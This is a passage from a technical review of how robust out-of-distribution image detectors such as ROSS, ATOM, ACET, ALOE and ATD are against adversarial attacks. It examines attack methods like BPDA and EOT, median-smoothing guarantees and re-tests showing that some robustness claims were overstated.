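This helps, for example, when a detector clips an activation $h$ at 1 and gives the result a weight of −2 in the score, so that it contributes $-2\min(h, 1)$. At $h = 1.3$ the contribution is −2 and the exact gradient is zero. With the identity as a stand-in for clipping, the gradient is −2, so the attack lowers $h$. If each step lowers it by 0.2, the contribution is still −2 after one step, then rises to −1.8 and −1.4. If the weight were +2, the attack would use the stand-in's gradient to push $h$ further above 1, wasting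 part of the perturbation because the contribution can't rise any further. An evaluator should therefore run the attack with and without the stand-in and keep the better result for each image.

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against the defence that turns each pixel value into a string of zeros and ones, replacing each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with this encoding and no adversarial training, the designers' attack reduced accuracy to 50% at $\varepsilon = 0.031$, and BPDA reduced it to 0%. With adversarial training added, accuracy fell from the claimed 80% to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

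The stand-in should be used only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it on the forward pass, the attack became much weaker or failed completely. The stand-in should also replace as little of the computation as possible. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence that drops random pixels and then reconstructs the image. Its designers had replaced both steps with the identity, although dropping pixels has a usable derivative and only the reconstruction needed a stand-in.

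Some detectors compute their score from gradients. *Identifying Untrustworthy Predictions in Neural Networks by Geometric Gradient Analysis* (Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) computes one gradient per class, keeps only the signs, and compares the resulting patterns. Attacking this score requires the derivative of a gradient, which is of little use in a ReLU network because each logit is piecewise linear. The paper's adapted attack therefore replaces the ReLUs with Softplus, a smooth function of similar shape. With a threshold that accepts 95% of correctly classified images, the detector caught 92.6% of ordinary PGD images on CIFAR-10 but only 69.7% of those from the adapted attack.

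The adapted attack also often failed to change the label. It succeeded on only 1,354 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, while PGD succeeded on all of them. Schwinn and colleagues warn that gradient obfuscation may have hampered the attack and invite others to try. The sign function is one possible cause, because it also has a zero derivative and needs a stand-in.

### Averaging gradients over the noise

For random scores, the standard repair is expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker maximizes the average score over the detector's random choices. If $n$ is the noise, the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients, which the attacker estimates from $m$ draws:

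$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_n\big[s(x+n)\big] = \mathbb{E}_n\big[\nabla s(x+n)\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla s(x+n_i).$$

At every PGD step, the attack draws $m$ new noise patterns, computes a gradient for each, and follows the sign of the average.

The number of draws needed depends on how much the gradients vary. Suppose the true average gradient at each pixel is 1 and single gradients have a standard deviation of 4. The average of $m$ gradients then has a standard deviation of $4/\sqrt{m}$, so four times as many draws halve the error. PGD uses only the sign of this average. If the errors are normally distributed, the sign is right with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{m}/4)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

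| Draws per step | Standard deviation of the average | Pixels moved the right way | Effect of the step, compared with an exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 60% | 20% |
| 4 | 2 | 69% | 38% |
| 16 | 1 | 84% | 68% |
| 64 | 0.5 | 98% | 95% |

An attacker who can compute 64 gradients can take 64 small steps with one draw each, instead of using all the gradients for one step. The errors partly cancel from step to step, and about 93% of the pixels move in the right direction overall, assuming that the average gradient stays the same along the way.

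Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found that this works in practice. They took five random defences that others had broken with EOT and attacked them again with a single draw per step, adjusting the step size and the number of steps. The attacks still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images. One attack needed 200 gradients per image instead of 30,000.

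Averaging over several noise draws starts to help when the noise is stronger. Gao and colleagues also attacked classifiers that add Gaussian noise to the image. At a standard deviation of 0.25, plain PGD did well when run for more steps. At 0.5, the attack succeeded 40.3% of the time with 100 steps and ten draws per step, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps and one draw per step.

The attack has to draw new noise at every step. One defence randomly resizes and pads images. Its designers attacked it using a small fixed set of random patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and called a larger attack computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to its patterns. They used EOT to reduce the accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier all ten times they ran it.

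EOT optimizes an attack for the average over many random draws, but a defence that makes one random choice per image uses a single draw. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) measures this mismatch for defences that clean the image with a diffusion model. The averaged gradient had a correlation of only 0.17 with the gradient for the noise used at test time, compared with 0.08 between the gradients for two different fixed draws. EOT should work better against a detector that combines many noisy copies of an image, because its score depends less on any single draw.

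Randomness can also help an attacker. If a detector accepts an image 10% of the time, an attacker who can submit it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting it accepted at least once. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) makes this objection and recommends also testing a deterministic version of every random defence.

### How ROSS scores an image

Stoica and colleagues propose ROSS, a detector that turns an existing score such as MSP or energy into a random one. They mainly use GEN, a generalized entropy of the class probabilities, as the base score. In the standard setting, ROSS works as follows.

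1. Make 25 copies of the image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every pixel.
2. Compute the base score of each copy.
3. Take the median $M$ of the 25 scores, and their median absolute deviation $D$, which is the median distance of the scores from $M$.
4. Combine them into

$$s_{\mathrm{ROSS}} = \min(S_{95}, M) + \max(0,\, M - S_{95})\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{D}\right).$$

The constant $S_{95}$ is set so that 95% of held-out in-distribution images have medians above it, and $\lambda$ is 0.05. A high and stable score earns a bonus because the scores of unfamiliar images are expected to fluctuate more under noise. Let $S_{95} = 0.6$. An image with a median of 0.8 gets a final score of 0.90 if $D = 0.1$ and 1.80 if $D = 0.01$. An image with a median of 0.5 gets a final score of 0.5 however stable it is. Scores below $S_{95}$ earn no bonus because some unfamiliar images have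 low but stable scores.

By the formula, $s_{\mathrm{ROSS}}$ reaches $S_{95}$ exactly when the median does. The bonus therefore cannot change any decision at that threshold, and an attacker who wants an OOD image accepted there can ignore the spread and just raise the median. The FPR should also be the same as for the median alone. On CIFAR-100 it nearly is (69.48% and 69.45%), but on CIFAR-10 ROSS lowers it from 53.79% to 45.77%. Random variation aside, this is possible only if the $S_{95}$ in use was too low for the test images.

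These are the AUCs (in percent) on CIFAR-10 after 40 steps of PGD in either direction.

| ε | GEN, OOD raised | ROSS, OOD raised | GEN, in-distribution lowered | ROSS, in-distribution lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 56.93 | 78.78 | 72.01 | 78.75 |
| 4/255 | 24.07 | 71.62 | 52.36 | 71.95 |
| 8/255 | 3.51 | 54.32 | 26.04 | 56.85 |

ROSS does about equally well in both directions, which is one of the paper's main claims. But its AUC of 54.32% is close to guessing, and the corresponding FPR is 88.08%. On CIFAR-100, its AUC under the strongest attack on OOD images is 43.94%, compared with 5.87% for GEN.

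### Which score the attack on ROSS followed

An attacker can differentiate ROSS from end to end whenever the base score can be differentiated, because adding noise, taking a median and taking an absolute value all have derivatives almost everywhere. Stoica and colleagues call the median and the spread "inherently resistant to gradient-based adversarial manipulation" because ROSS computes them without gradients, but that doesn't prevent an attacker from computing gradients through them.

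The attack behind the main results passed through neither the noise nor the median. According to the paper and its appendix, PGD followed the gradient of the base score in the standard evaluation. In effect, this was a transfer attack with the undefended score as the surrogate. The AUCs for ROSS are still valid upper bounds on the worst case, but they aren't comparable with those for GEN, because the attack targeted GEN directly and ROSS only indirectly. If the attack had passed through the noise and the median, with enough draws and steps, the difference between 3.51% and 54.32% would be much better evidence of robustness.

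The relative sizes of the perturbation and the noise suggest that this matters. A perturbation of 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by a Euclidean distance of at most 1.7, while ROSS's noise moves each copy by about 5.5. PGD on the base score may find a narrow peak close to the image but far from where the noisy copies land. The paper's results at different noise levels, for attacks that raise the scores of OOD images with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, are consistent with this explanation, but also with real robustness.

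| Standard deviation of the noise | Clean AUC (%) | AUC under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.15 | 18.94 |
| 0.05 | 89.55 | 43.85 |
| 0.1 | 84.72 | 54.32 |
| 0.25 | 58.84 | 50.46 |

More noise may smooth away real weaknesses, but it also makes the base score's gradient a worse guide to the median score. If an attack that ignores the noise becomes less successful as noise increases, we can't tell how much each effect contributed.

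Stoica and colleagues defend using the base score by arguing that it gives the most precise gradient, whereas EOT relies on noisy estimates. They also cite Gao and colleagues for the view that EOT brings no advantage unless the noise is substantial (0.5 or more). But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, even "standard" PGD ran through the defence, with a new noise draw at every step. Their result suggests that an attack on ROSS can do without averaging if it runs long enough, but not that it can leave out the noise, which is what Stoica and colleagues need.

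They also tried an EOT attack on ROSS itself, with $N = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 4/255$. It was weaker than PGD on the base score, leaving the AUC about 3 points higher and the FPR about 7 points lower. This is better evidence that the EOT attack was weak than that ROSS is robust, because the direct attack missed stronger perturbations that the transferred one found in the same ball. Their black-box attacks were also too weak, since they could not reliably degrade ROSS at up to 8/255, where PGD on the base score had cut its AUC by 30 points.

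A better attack could use the fact that the median reaches $S_{95}$ when more than half of the copies do:

```
x = best image found by PGD on the base score
repeat 400 times:
    draw 25 new noise patterns n_1, ..., n_25
    s_i = base score of x + n_i
    J = average over i of sigmoid((s_i - S95) / T)
    move every pixel by a small step along the sign of the gradient of J
    project x back into the perturbation ball
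score x with fresh noise
```

The sigmoid is a smooth stand-in for counting the copies above the threshold. The constant $T$ has to be wide enough for copies far below the threshold to contribute a gradient. This takes 10,000 gradients per image, which is affordable because the copies run in parallel. (For the same reason, ROSS takes only 11.43 milliseconds per image, compared with 9.6 for MSP.)

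Fixing the 25 noise patterns and attacking the resulting deterministic detector would also help. If the attack beats the fixed version but fails on fresh noise, it has overfitted to those patterns and needs more draws. If it fails even on the fixed version, the noise isn't the main obstacle.

Stoica and colleagues claim less in their conclusion than in the phrase about inherent resistance. They describe ROSS as a lightweight first line of defence that needs no retraining, and concede that adversarially trained detectors may do better against stronger attacks. They presented it at CVPR in June 2026, and the only published measurements of its robustness still seem to be their own.

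### What median smoothing can prove

The strongest argument for ROSS is that a median over noisy copies has a mathematical guarantee, which Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proved in *Detection as Regression*. The guarantee holds for any base score, however fragile, and against any attack whose perturbation stays within a given Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes).

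Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $q$ the share of an OOD image's noisy copies that score at least $\tau$. A perturbation of length $r$ can raise this share to at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

The median reaches $\tau$ only if the share reaches one half, and $\Phi^{-1}(1/2) = 0$. So if $q < \Phi(-r/\sigma)$, no perturbation of length $r$ or less can get the image accepted. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $r = 0.1$, this guarantee requires $q$ to be below about 16%.

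At the settings ROSS uses, the guarantee covers only small perturbations. On CIFAR-10, an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ contains perturbations with $\ell_2$ length up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{3072} \approx 55\,\varepsilon$.

| ε | Longest perturbation in the ball | Share of copies that must stay below τ's level |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | more than 98.5% |
| 2/255 | 0.43 | all but 7 in a million |
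| 4/255 | 0.87 | all but 2 in $10^{18}$ |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | all but 5 in $10^{68}$ |

Sampling limits the guarantee further. If none of 25 copies reaches $\tau$, we can be 99.9% confident only that $q$ is below 24%. That rules out perturbations of up to 0.07, which covers a ball of radius 0.3/255, less than a third of one brightness level. With 2,000 copies, the number Chiang and colleagues used, the radius grows to about 1.2/255. The guarantee applies to the median over infinitely many copies, so a detector that samples 25 can still accept an image by luck. The theorem therefore gives no useful support for ROSS at 8/255, but it doesn't show that ROSS is weak there.

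Chiang and colleagues found a similar gap when they smoothed YOLOv3, a network that finds objects in pictures. Its average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, was 32% without an attack, and they could guarantee only 4% for perturbations of length up to 0.36. But an attack with 20 PGD steps and 5 noise draws per step reduced the share of objects found by just 1.1%. They concluded that the guarantee was probably loose. A weak attack could also explain the gap, since 100 gradients are few for a noisy score.

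### Sixteen detectors and attacks that ignored them

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 post-hoc detectors, including ReAct, ASH and KNN. They altered in-distribution images until the classifier's label changed, without using the detector in any attack, and then checked whether the detector flagged the results as OOD. They count flagging as a success, whereas Azizmalayeri and colleagues want the detector to keep accepting such images.

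They used PGD, the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), DeepFool and masked PGD. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and masked PGD changes one patch of the image by any amount. These are some of the AUCs (in percent) for a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet, with $\varepsilon = 4/255$ for PGD and FGSM.

| Detector | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | Masked PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
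| MSP | 4.08 | 70.45 | 60.76 | 22.21 |
| Energy | 0.12 | 74.42 | 63.79 | 10.64 |
| ReAct | 4.15 | 74.14 | 62.88 | 20.13 |
| ASH | 0.19 | 69.99 | 60.88 | 8.49 |
| KNN | 55.74 | 68.43 | 58.09 | 48.40 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.95 | 52.93 | 49.18 | 89.98 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.23 | 73.33 | 65.11 | 50.99 |

Lorenz and colleagues judge all 16 detectors inadequate and credit only the two Mahalanobis detectors with partial success. Clipping and pruning activations gave almost no protection against PGD. The AUCs are probably very low because PGD keeps perturbing the input after the label has changed, which makes the classifier highly confident in the wrong class. DeepFool stops near the boundary between two classes, where confidence is low, which would explain why MSP works better against it.

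The 99.95% for the Mahalanobis score doesn't show that it is robust, because the PGD attack didn't optimize for keeping the features close to a class mean. The score's performance collapsed when Chen and colleagues attacked it directly, on OOD images from a smaller dataset.

Lorenz and colleagues propose a roadmap with four levels:

- **Level 1:** test against strong attacks with well-chosen settings, and leave out FGSM because a single step is too weak.
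- **Level 2:** use larger datasets and models, preferably ImageNet, instead of only a small network on CIFAR-10.
- **Level 3:** work out how an attacker might get round the detector, for instance with BPDA.
- **Level 4:** face adaptive attacks, or OOD images altered to look in-distribution.

They want every new detector to reach at least level 1. They include level 4 for the sake of integrity, but do not believe that resisting adaptive attacks is "the ultimate goal for OOD detectors". There is a reasonable case for this view, since most detectors are meant to catch unusual inputs that occur naturally, and Lorenz and colleagues observe that detectors rarely do well on both natural and adversarial inputs. A designer who claims only to detect natural inputs does not need to test against adaptive attacks. But a claim of adversarial robustness has to hold at level 4, and the Mahalanobis score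 shows that a good result at level 1 is little evidence that it does.

Stoica and colleagues have since attacked several post-hoc detectors by targeting their scores directly. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, raising the scores of OOD images reduced the AUC to 5.62% for ODIN and 17.86% for fDBD, which estimates how far an image's features are from the classifier's decision boundaries. ODIN shifts each image slightly to raise the classifier's confidence before scoring it, while a newer method, PRO, shifts it to lower the confidence.

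These built-in shifts help against attacks in one direction and can hurt in the other. On CIFAR-100 at 4/255, adding PRO to fDBD raised the AUC from 32.94% to 38.82% when the attack lowered in-distribution scores, but reduced it from 30.40% to 28.38% when the attack raised OOD scores. The attack on PRO also appears to have targeted only the base score. An attack that backpropagated through PRO's inner steps, using a differentiable approximation wherever they take the sign of a gradient, might lower both AUCs with PRO.

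## Robustness claims re-tested with stronger attacks

To make a detector robust, designers usually attack it during training and train it to give the right answer on the inputs the attack finds. They then measure its robustness with a second attack, which is often similar to the first. ATOM, the best-known detector of this kind, kept an AUC of almost 89% under attack in its designers' tests. Other researchers later used a stronger attack on the released network, within a smaller perturbation ball, and found that it lacked most of this robustness.

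### Training on attacked outliers

ACET, ATOM and ALOE all extend outlier exposure by attacking the auxiliary images during training. ACET originally used random noise as auxiliary images, but Chen and colleagues retrained it on 80 Million Tiny Images to compare it fairly with ATOM. All the ACET results below are for their version.

ATOM has an extra class for OOD images. For training images $x$ with labels $y$ and auxiliary images $z$, its loss is

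$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{z'\in B(z,\varepsilon)} -\log p_{K+1}(z')\Big],$$

with $\lambda = 1$. The second term is large if any point in the ball around an outlier looks in-distribution. Finding the true maximum would take a perfect attack, so training uses five steps of PGD instead. Each step is 2/255, and the search starts at a random point in a ball of radius 8/255. Chen and colleagues attack half of the outliers in each batch and leave the other half clean. They do the same for ACET.

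ATOM's full name is "adversarial training with informative outlier mining". The mining selects new outliers for each pass through the training data:

1. Draw 400,000 auxiliary images at random.
2. Compute $p_{K+1}$ for each and sort the images from lowest to highest.
3. Skip a share $q$ of the list and keep the next 100,000 images.
4. Train on these.

The network is most likely to accept the first images in the list, so training on them should help the most. But near-duplicates of CIFAR pictures in Tiny Images also end up at the front. The designers therefore skip the first eighth of the list for CIFAR-10 and the first half for CIFAR-100.

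Both parts of the method seemed necessary in the paper's tests. The AUCs below are percentages, and the attack is PGD at 8/255 on OOD images.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mined outliers, no attack in training | 99.28 | 1.22 | 92.61 | 0.76 |
| Random outliers, attacked in training | 99.11 | 68.64 | 89.62 | 58.84 |
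| ATOM (mined and attacked) | 99.20 | 88.94 | 93.06 | 88.03 |

Chen and colleagues also prove that mining helps in a simplified setting, where the in-distribution data follow a Gaussian and the detector accepts everything inside a sphere. The theorem bounds that detector's errors under perturbation but does not cover trained networks.

ALOE (adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure) comes from the same group. It has no extra class, and it attacks the in-distribution training images as well:

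$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)} -\log p_y(x')\Big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{z'\in B(z,\varepsilon)} -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(z')\Big].$$

The first attack tries to make the classifier miss the right label. The second tries to make the class probabilities of an outlier unequal.

### How ATOM's designers tested it

The attacked AUCs of 88.94% and 88.03% are averages over six OOD datasets. ACET reached 78.05% on CIFAR-10 and 59.45% on CIFAR-100. The attack was the designers' usual PGD with 40 steps and one random start. For ATOM, it maximized $-\log p_{K+1}$.

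This objective is consistent, because it rises whenever ATOM's detection score rises. But the training attack maximized the same function, within the same perturbation ball and from the same kind of starting point. If training flattened the score around such points, the test attack also started in a flat region.

Chen and colleagues also used the attack to choose $q$. They picked the value with the lowest average FPR on held-out Tiny Images, which included the FPR under PGD. For CIFAR-10, the chosen setting had an FPR of 5.42% under PGD, while the four alternatives ranged from 9.80% to 22.08%. A setting that merely made the gradients useless to the attack would have scored as well on this measure as one that made the detector robust.

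The results for the separate datasets contain a warning sign. These are ATOM's AUCs (in percent) on CIFAR-10.

| OOD images | Clean | After 40 steps of PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN, cropped | 99.53 | 99.49 |
| LSUN, resized | 99.33 | 71.84 |
| iSUN | 99.34 | 68.44 |
| Textures | 99.47 | 96.47 |
| Places365 | 97.92 | 97.78 |
| SVHN | about 99.6 | about 99.6 |

On half of the datasets, the attack changed the AUC by less than 0.2 points. Either ATOM was almost perfectly robust on them, at a radius where undefended detectors lose nearly all their ability to detect outliers, or the attack barely worked. The large drops on resized LSUN and iSUN, which also contain scenes, make near-perfect robustness on the others harder to believe.

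ATOM's designers also tried a stronger attack, with 100 steps and five random restarts. It reduced ATOM's AUC to 83.78% on CIFAR-10 and 82.32% on CIFAR-100, and ACET's to 76.29% and 48.77%. They used this result to show that ATOM still beat ACET. But the main attack had not found the worst perturbations, since a longer search of the same kind lowered all four AUCs.

### The released models in a smaller ball

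Meinke and colleagues attacked the released ATOM and ACET networks at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ (2.55/255) with the same set of attacks they used on ProoD. These attacks take 3,900 gradient steps and 5,000 Square Attack queries per image, compared with 40 gradient steps in the original test. The AUCs are percentages.

| In-distribution data | OOD images | ATOM, clean | ATOM, attacked | ACET, clean | ACET, attacked |
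|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 93.7 | 14.4 | 91.2 | 80.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.6 | 8.6 | 95.3 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN classrooms | 99.7 | 40.0 | 98.9 | 95.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Smooth noise | 99.6 | 18.8 | 99.9 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 64.3 | 0.2 | 79.8 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 93.6 | 0.2 | 90.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN classrooms | 97.5 | 9.3 | 96.0 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Smooth noise | 98.5 | 15.0 | 92.9 | 0.3 |

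Both groups tested the same CIFAR-10 network on SVHN, so their results can be compared directly. The original attack, which allowed perturbations of up to 8/255, left ATOM's AUC at about 99.6%. The new attack cut it to 8.6% with perturbations of at most 0.01. Since 0.01 is smaller than 8/255, the original attack could have used every image the new one found. Apart from sampling differences (Meinke and colleagues used 1,000 SVHN images and Chen and colleagues used 10,000), ATOM's worst-case AUC at 8/255 therefore cannot be higher than 8.6%.

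Ordinary outlier exposure, which doesn't use attacks in training, scored between 0.4% and 15.2% on the four CIFAR-10 tests. ATOM scored only somewhat higher, though it took 21 hours to train instead of 5. Meinke and colleagues call the original claims a "gross overestimation of robustness".

ACET on CIFAR-10 is the exception, keeping an AUC between 80.5% and 98.3% under the attacks that broke the other three networks. The two groups' results for it are also compatible, since its AUC on SVHN was lower at 8/255 (69.42%) than in the smaller ball (87.6%), as expected. A better attack might lower these figures, but the re-test gives no reason to think the original evaluation of this network was badly wrong.

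Classification accuracy is a further hint that ACET's robustness on CIFAR-10 is real. An ordinary network of the same design was 94.39% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 75.05% accurate on CIFAR-100.

| Released network | Accuracy (%) | Change from ordinary network | AUC in the re-test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM, CIFAR-10 | 95.20 | +0.81 | 8.6 to 40.0 |
| ACET, CIFAR-10 | 91.48 | −2.91 | 80.5 to 98.3 |
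| ATOM, CIFAR-100 | 75.06 | +0.01 | 0.2 to 15.0 |
| ACET, CIFAR-100 | 74.43 | −0.62 | 0.0 to 2.1 |

The only network that stayed robust is also the only one that lost much accuracy. With only four networks, this could be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that the other three learned some easier way to defeat the training attack. ACET succeeded on one dataset and failed on the other, so one robust network is not enough to show that its training method is reliable. Meinke and colleagues also got inconsistent results when they retrained networks with both methods.

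### Why the first attack failed

Nobody has isolated the cause of the overestimate. The re-test changed the number of steps, starting points, step rule and type of search all at once, and Meinke and colleagues report only the AUC for the best result on each image.

Too short a search probably doesn't fully explain ATOM's earlier result. Going from 40 gradient steps to 500 lowered its AUC by only 5 or 6 points. The new attack lowered it far more within a much smaller perturbation ball, so its search must have differed in more than length.

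The starting points are a more likely cause. Both of the original attacks started at uniform random points, like the attack used in training. The new attacks also started from images with lowered contrast and images with almost invisible noise, and Square Attack started from stripes. If training flattened the score mainly around uniform random starts, some of the new attacks would have started outside the flat region.

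Saturation may have contributed to the first attack's failure. Chen and colleagues observed that when they trained without mining, $p_{K+1}$ soon came close to 1 for most auxiliary images. But the new attacks were subject to the same problem because they maximized the detection score, not the logits. If saturation stopped the first attack, the extra starts or Square Attack must have overcome it.

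For ACET there is another candidate, because its original attack used an inconsistent objective. ACET's score is the MSP, but the attack maximized

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k ,$$

which can be large just because one class has a tiny probability. Take ten classes and two possible results of an attack:

| Probabilities | Attack's objective | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| One class at $10^{-20}$, the other nine equal | 6.58 | 0.11 |
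| One class at 0.99, the other nine equal | 6.12 | 0.99 |

The attack ranks the first result above the second, although the detector would easily flag the first and be fooled by the second. In practice the objective often works well enough, as it did against ordinary outlier exposure. But when Chen and colleagues trained outlier exposure on crops from ImageNet instead of Tiny Images, the same attack left an AUC of 43.88%, which is suspiciously high for a detector with no defence. This flaw could help explain why ACET seemed to keep 59.45% on CIFAR-100. It can't explain ATOM's result, because ATOM's attack used a consistent objective.

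Running each part of the new attack separately on the released networks would settle much of this. One could also start the original PGD near the images that fooled ATOM at 0.01 and check whether it can increase its objective from there.

### A second test of ATOM, at the original radius

Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked ATOM at 8/255 with 100 steps of PGD. Their AUCs, converted to percentages, are:

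| In-distribution data | Clean | In-distribution images attacked | OOD images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.3 | 15.6 | 44.7 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 92.5 | 8.9 | 72.8 | 8.5 |

ATOM's designers never claimed that it would resist attacks on in-distribution images, so the relevant column is attacked OOD images. On CIFAR-10, the 44.7% is about half what they reported, but still higher than all four of Meinke and colleagues' results, which used a much smaller ball. The gap is even wider on CIFAR-100, with 72.8% in the larger ball and at most 15.0% in the smaller one.

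Allowing larger perturbations can't make the same network safer on the same images. If the tests were comparable, the 100-step attack would also have missed many harmful perturbations, but the test images differ. Azizmalayeri and colleagues average over eight datasets, including MNIST, flowers, birds and household objects, and the only image source both groups used is LSUN. It is also unclear whether they attacked the released weights or trained their own ATOM network.

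A strict comparison is therefore impossible. The 72.8% could be correct if ATOM was far more robust on those eight datasets, or if the network was different. It seems at least as likely that the attack was weak, since ATOM also resisted the designers' 100-step attack on CIFAR-100 and then collapsed under a more varied one. Either way, 72.8% is only an upper bound on the worst-case AUC for that network and those images, and it does not support the original claim.

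### ALOE and OSAD

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also attacked the detection scores of ALOE and OSAD. OSAD's designers had tested it only by attacking the classifier. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained both methods with a perturbation radius of 8/255 and attacked them with 10 steps at the same radius. For comparison, the table includes HAT, a classifier adversarially trained without OOD images. OpenMax is a detection score that corrects the logits using a statistical distribution fitted to each class.

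| Detector and score | In-distribution data | Clean | In-distribution attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOE, MSP | CIFAR-10 | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| OSAD, OpenMax | CIFAR-10 | 82.7 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 25.1 |
| HAT, OpenMax | CIFAR-10 | 82.1 | 61.3 | 64.8 | 41.5 |
| ALOE, MSP | CIFAR-100 | 70.1 | 43.8 | 31.7 | 12.7 |
| OSAD, OpenMax | CIFAR-100 | 64.7 | 32.5 | 33.0 | 12.3 |
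| HAT, OpenMax | CIFAR-100 | 70.3 | 46.2 | 46.2 | 26.3 |

HAT did better than ALOE on attacked OOD images, even though ALOE had trained on attacked outliers. This may be partly because those outliers were too unlike the test images. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that ALOE's strategy works only when the two are similar. In support of this view, ALOE's AUC on attacked OOD images was about 75% for LSUN and iSUN but only 43% to 52% for the other six datasets.

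The low numbers in the last column are harder to interpret. Attacking both kinds of image lowers the in-distribution scores and raises the OOD scores, so the AUC can fall below 50% even if neither attack is very successful. According to the paper's own appendix, attacking one kind of image at a time is more reasonable in practice.

These results also don't refute ALOE's original claim. According to Azizmalayeri and colleagues, ALOE's designers considered perturbations of only 1/255 on CIFAR-10. Retraining and attacking the method at 8/255 shows that it does not scale well to larger perturbations, but does not test how robust the original network was at 1/255.

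### ATD

Azizmalayeri and colleagues built their own detector, ATD (adversarially trained discriminator), to fix these weaknesses. It has three parts:

- The **feature extractor** $h$ is a HAT classifier without its last layer. Its weights stay fixed.
- The **generator** $G$ turns random noise $n$ into artificial feature vectors that are meant to look in-distribution.
- The **discriminator** $D$ takes a feature vector and outputs the detection score, between 0 and 1.

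The discriminator is trained to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \min_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)} D(h(x'))\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\Big(1-\max_{z'\in B(z,\varepsilon)} D(h(z'))\Big)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1-D(G(n)))\big],$$

while the generator tries to minimize the last term. The three terms cover attacked in-distribution images, attacked pictures of food (from the Food-101 dataset) and generated features, with $\alpha = 0.5$. Training does not attack the generated features, because the generator already tries to make them deceptive. Generating features instead of whole images makes the generator's task easier, so it can cover a wider range of outliers.

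ATD's AUCs under 100 steps of PGD, again as percentages, are:

| In-distribution data | ε | Clean | In-distribution attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 94.3 | 91.5 | 91.9 | 88.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4/255 | 87.7 | 81.8 | 81.7 | 74.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 87.7 | 73.4 | 73.9 | 55.3 |

Much of the robustness comes from the feature extractor. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced HAT with an ordinary network, the AUC on attacked OOD images from the 8/255 test on CIFAR-10 fell to 14.7%. When they kept HAT but trained the discriminator without attacks, the AUC was still 72.0%. This makes the claim more believable than ATOM's. An attack can fool the discriminator only by changing features that were already hard to change before the discriminator was trained, and adversarially trained classifiers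 have held up much better against strong attacks than most other defences.

The attack was fairly limited, with one random start and steps of about 0.2/255. The AUC stopped falling after about 50 steps, and the designers conclude that 100 steps are more than enough. But the plateau shows only that this search had stopped making progress, which also happens when PGD gets stuck on a flat score.

They also tried AutoAttack, which lowered the AUCs by at most 0.8 points. Unmodified AutoAttack doesn't suit a detector with a single output like ATD's, and the appendix doesn't explain how they adapted it, so it is hard to tell how much the small difference means. Neither attack used the varied starting points that broke ATOM, and the transfer test used only single gradient steps.

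Li and colleagues have since attacked ATD independently, using 10 steps of PGD at 8/255 on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. They measured AUCs of 79.63% on CIFAR-10 and 66.18% on CIFAR-100, more than 10 points above the designers' own results. They used different test datasets, and their attack was probably weaker. They also report 72.56% for ATOM on CIFAR-10 in this setting, compared with 6.7% in the test by Azizmalayeri and colleagues. They say ATOM needs Food-101 as outlier data, so the network they tested was not the released one.

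### SaGD and attacks that help the detector

Li and colleagues ran these tests to compare ATD and ATOM with a new detector, SaGD (sharpness-aware geometric defence). SaGD needs no outliers for training. It maps images into two curved spaces, one spherical and one hyperbolic, where images of the same class should lie close together. Training uses images perturbed by Jitter, an attack that adds noise to its objective, and favours network weights around which the loss changes slowly. The detection score is the negative of the distance from an image's features to their k-th nearest neighbour in the training set.

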